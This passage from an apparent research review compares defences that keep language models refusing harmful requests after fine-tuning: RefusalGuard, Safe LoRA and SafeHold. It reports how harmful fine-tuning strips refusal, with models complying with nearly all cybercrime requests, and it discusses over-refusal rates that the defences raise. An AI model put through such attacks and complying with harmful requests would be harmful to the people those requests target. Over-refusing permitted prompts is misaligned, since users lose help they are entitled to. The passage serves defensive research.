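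Some developers try to protect refusal by keeping fine-tuning from changing how the model represents it. ProCon, a 2025 method by Du and colleagues, penalizes changes in the activations along the refusal direction.

Asif and Amiri (2026), in *RefusalGuard*, protect several refusal directions at once. They freeze the model's weights and train small modules that edit its activations. The training loss is

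$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}\,\lVert P(\tilde{x} - x) \rVert^2$$

where $\tilde{x}$ is the edited activation and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The matrix $P$ keeps only the part of the edit that lies within the refusal directions, so edits at right angles to them cost nothing.

Researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on ten harmful examples. The attack success rate on AdvBench was 70.5% with ordinary LoRA and 0.85% with their method. Similar edits without the method's penalty also damaged refusal, so freezing the weights wasn't enough. Accuracy on GSM8K was lower with the protection, at 67.0% instead of 76.0%.

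The safety result may be less impressive than it looks. ASR and the refusal rate add up to 100% throughout the results, so ASR apparently counts every answer that isn't a refusal as a successful attack. Another column, which seems to give the share of answers with the highest harmfulness rating, shows 21% for the same model and test. If that reading is right, many answers counted as refusals were harmful.

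Ruellan and Benavides-Prado also tested Safe LoRA, a 2024 method that compares each weight change from fine-tuning with the weight difference between the chat model and its version before chat training. If the two align poorly, it projects the change onto that difference. On Llama, Safe LoRA lowered average ASR from 38.3% to 20.3% and raised over-refusal on OR-Bench-hard from 11.1% to 43.7%. Both rates moved a little more than halfway back to the starting model's (author's calculation), as expected if recovery was partial.

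On Mistral, Safe LoRA's effect depended on its threshold for a poor fit. It didn't help at the standard setting, but at a stricter one, tested in only one task order, the attack success rate fell from 77.5% to 50.4%, close to the starting 52.1%.

Preserving the old mechanism seems to restore the old behavior, including its faults. This suits a developer whose starting model already refuses well.

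### Models that detect harm and still comply

A model can recover only if it can still recognize harm after fine-tuning. Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* by training three models on 300 harmful requests with harmful answers, a much harsher condition than ordinary fine-tuning. Afterwards, the models complied with 97% to 98% of HarmBench's cybercrime requests.

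The researchers then trained probes, simple classifiers that use only the model's activations to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. In the later layers, the probes gave a randomly chosen harmful request a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one more than 97% of the time. The probes worked about as well on the damaged models as on the starting ones.

The information about harm therefore survived, but the result doesn't show that the model still used it. Tian and colleagues trained a new probe for each model, so the information could have moved. They point out that the result doesn't prove the original safety mechanism is unchanged. A probe can also succeed by detecting differences in topic or wording. Testing it on harmful and harmless requests with nearly the same words would give stronger evidence that it detects harm.

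Another of their measurements suggests that the information did move. The direction separating harmful from harmless requests rotated by 54.4° on average across five models. If later layers still used the old direction, they would pick up only 58% of a signal of the same strength (author's calculation). This is one way a model could register harm but fail to refuse.

#### SafeHold

Tian and colleagues' defense, SafeHold, works much like replay. At every update it trains on eight AdvBench requests, each paired with the same refusal. Its loss has the same three parts as Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's combined training, except that SafeHold matches the starting model's probabilities only at the first token of the answer. The table shows average ASR across five models and three tests of harmful coding requests.

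| Training | Average ASR |
|---|---|
| Starting models | 52.0% |
| Harmful data only | 95.1% |
| With matching of the first token's probabilities | 71.9% |
| With the full refusal | 43.3% |
| With both (SafeHold) | 23.1% |

SafeHold reduced the rotation to 20.4°. A smaller rotation went with safer behavior, unlike in Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's experiment, but the comparison here was with training on harmful answers.

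Training on the whole refusal mattered. When the researchers kept the matching but trained on only the first token of the refusal, average ASR was 61.7%. One of their fine-tuned models also began with a refusal but then gave harmful content on 22 of 32 requests where its initial probability of refusing was above 90%. Measuring a refusal direction before the answer begins can't reveal such failures.

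SafeHold's ASR ended well below that of the starting models, so it did more than restore their original safety. Its over-refusal rate on XSTest was only 2.7%, compared with 4.3% for the starting models, which would suggest that it did not make the models more cautious in general. But on the same test, models trained only on harmful data refused 59% of safe prompts while complying with 95% of harmful ones. This result is strange enough that the over-refusal figures need checking.

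#### Which explanation the internal evidence favors

The evidence favors recovery for distillation. On Llama, the direction, its length, the model's dependence on it and the model's behavior all stayed near their starting values. On Mistral, they ended up slightly further from those values.

After supervised replay, Mistral's answers suggested general caution more than recovery, and the added refusals that survived ablation are consistent with that. On Llama, the internal results show that refusal works differently after supervised replay, but not whether the model has a new way to recognize harm or is only more inclined to refuse. None of these measurements rules out that a direction or probe separating harmful from harmless prompts is responding partly to alarming words.
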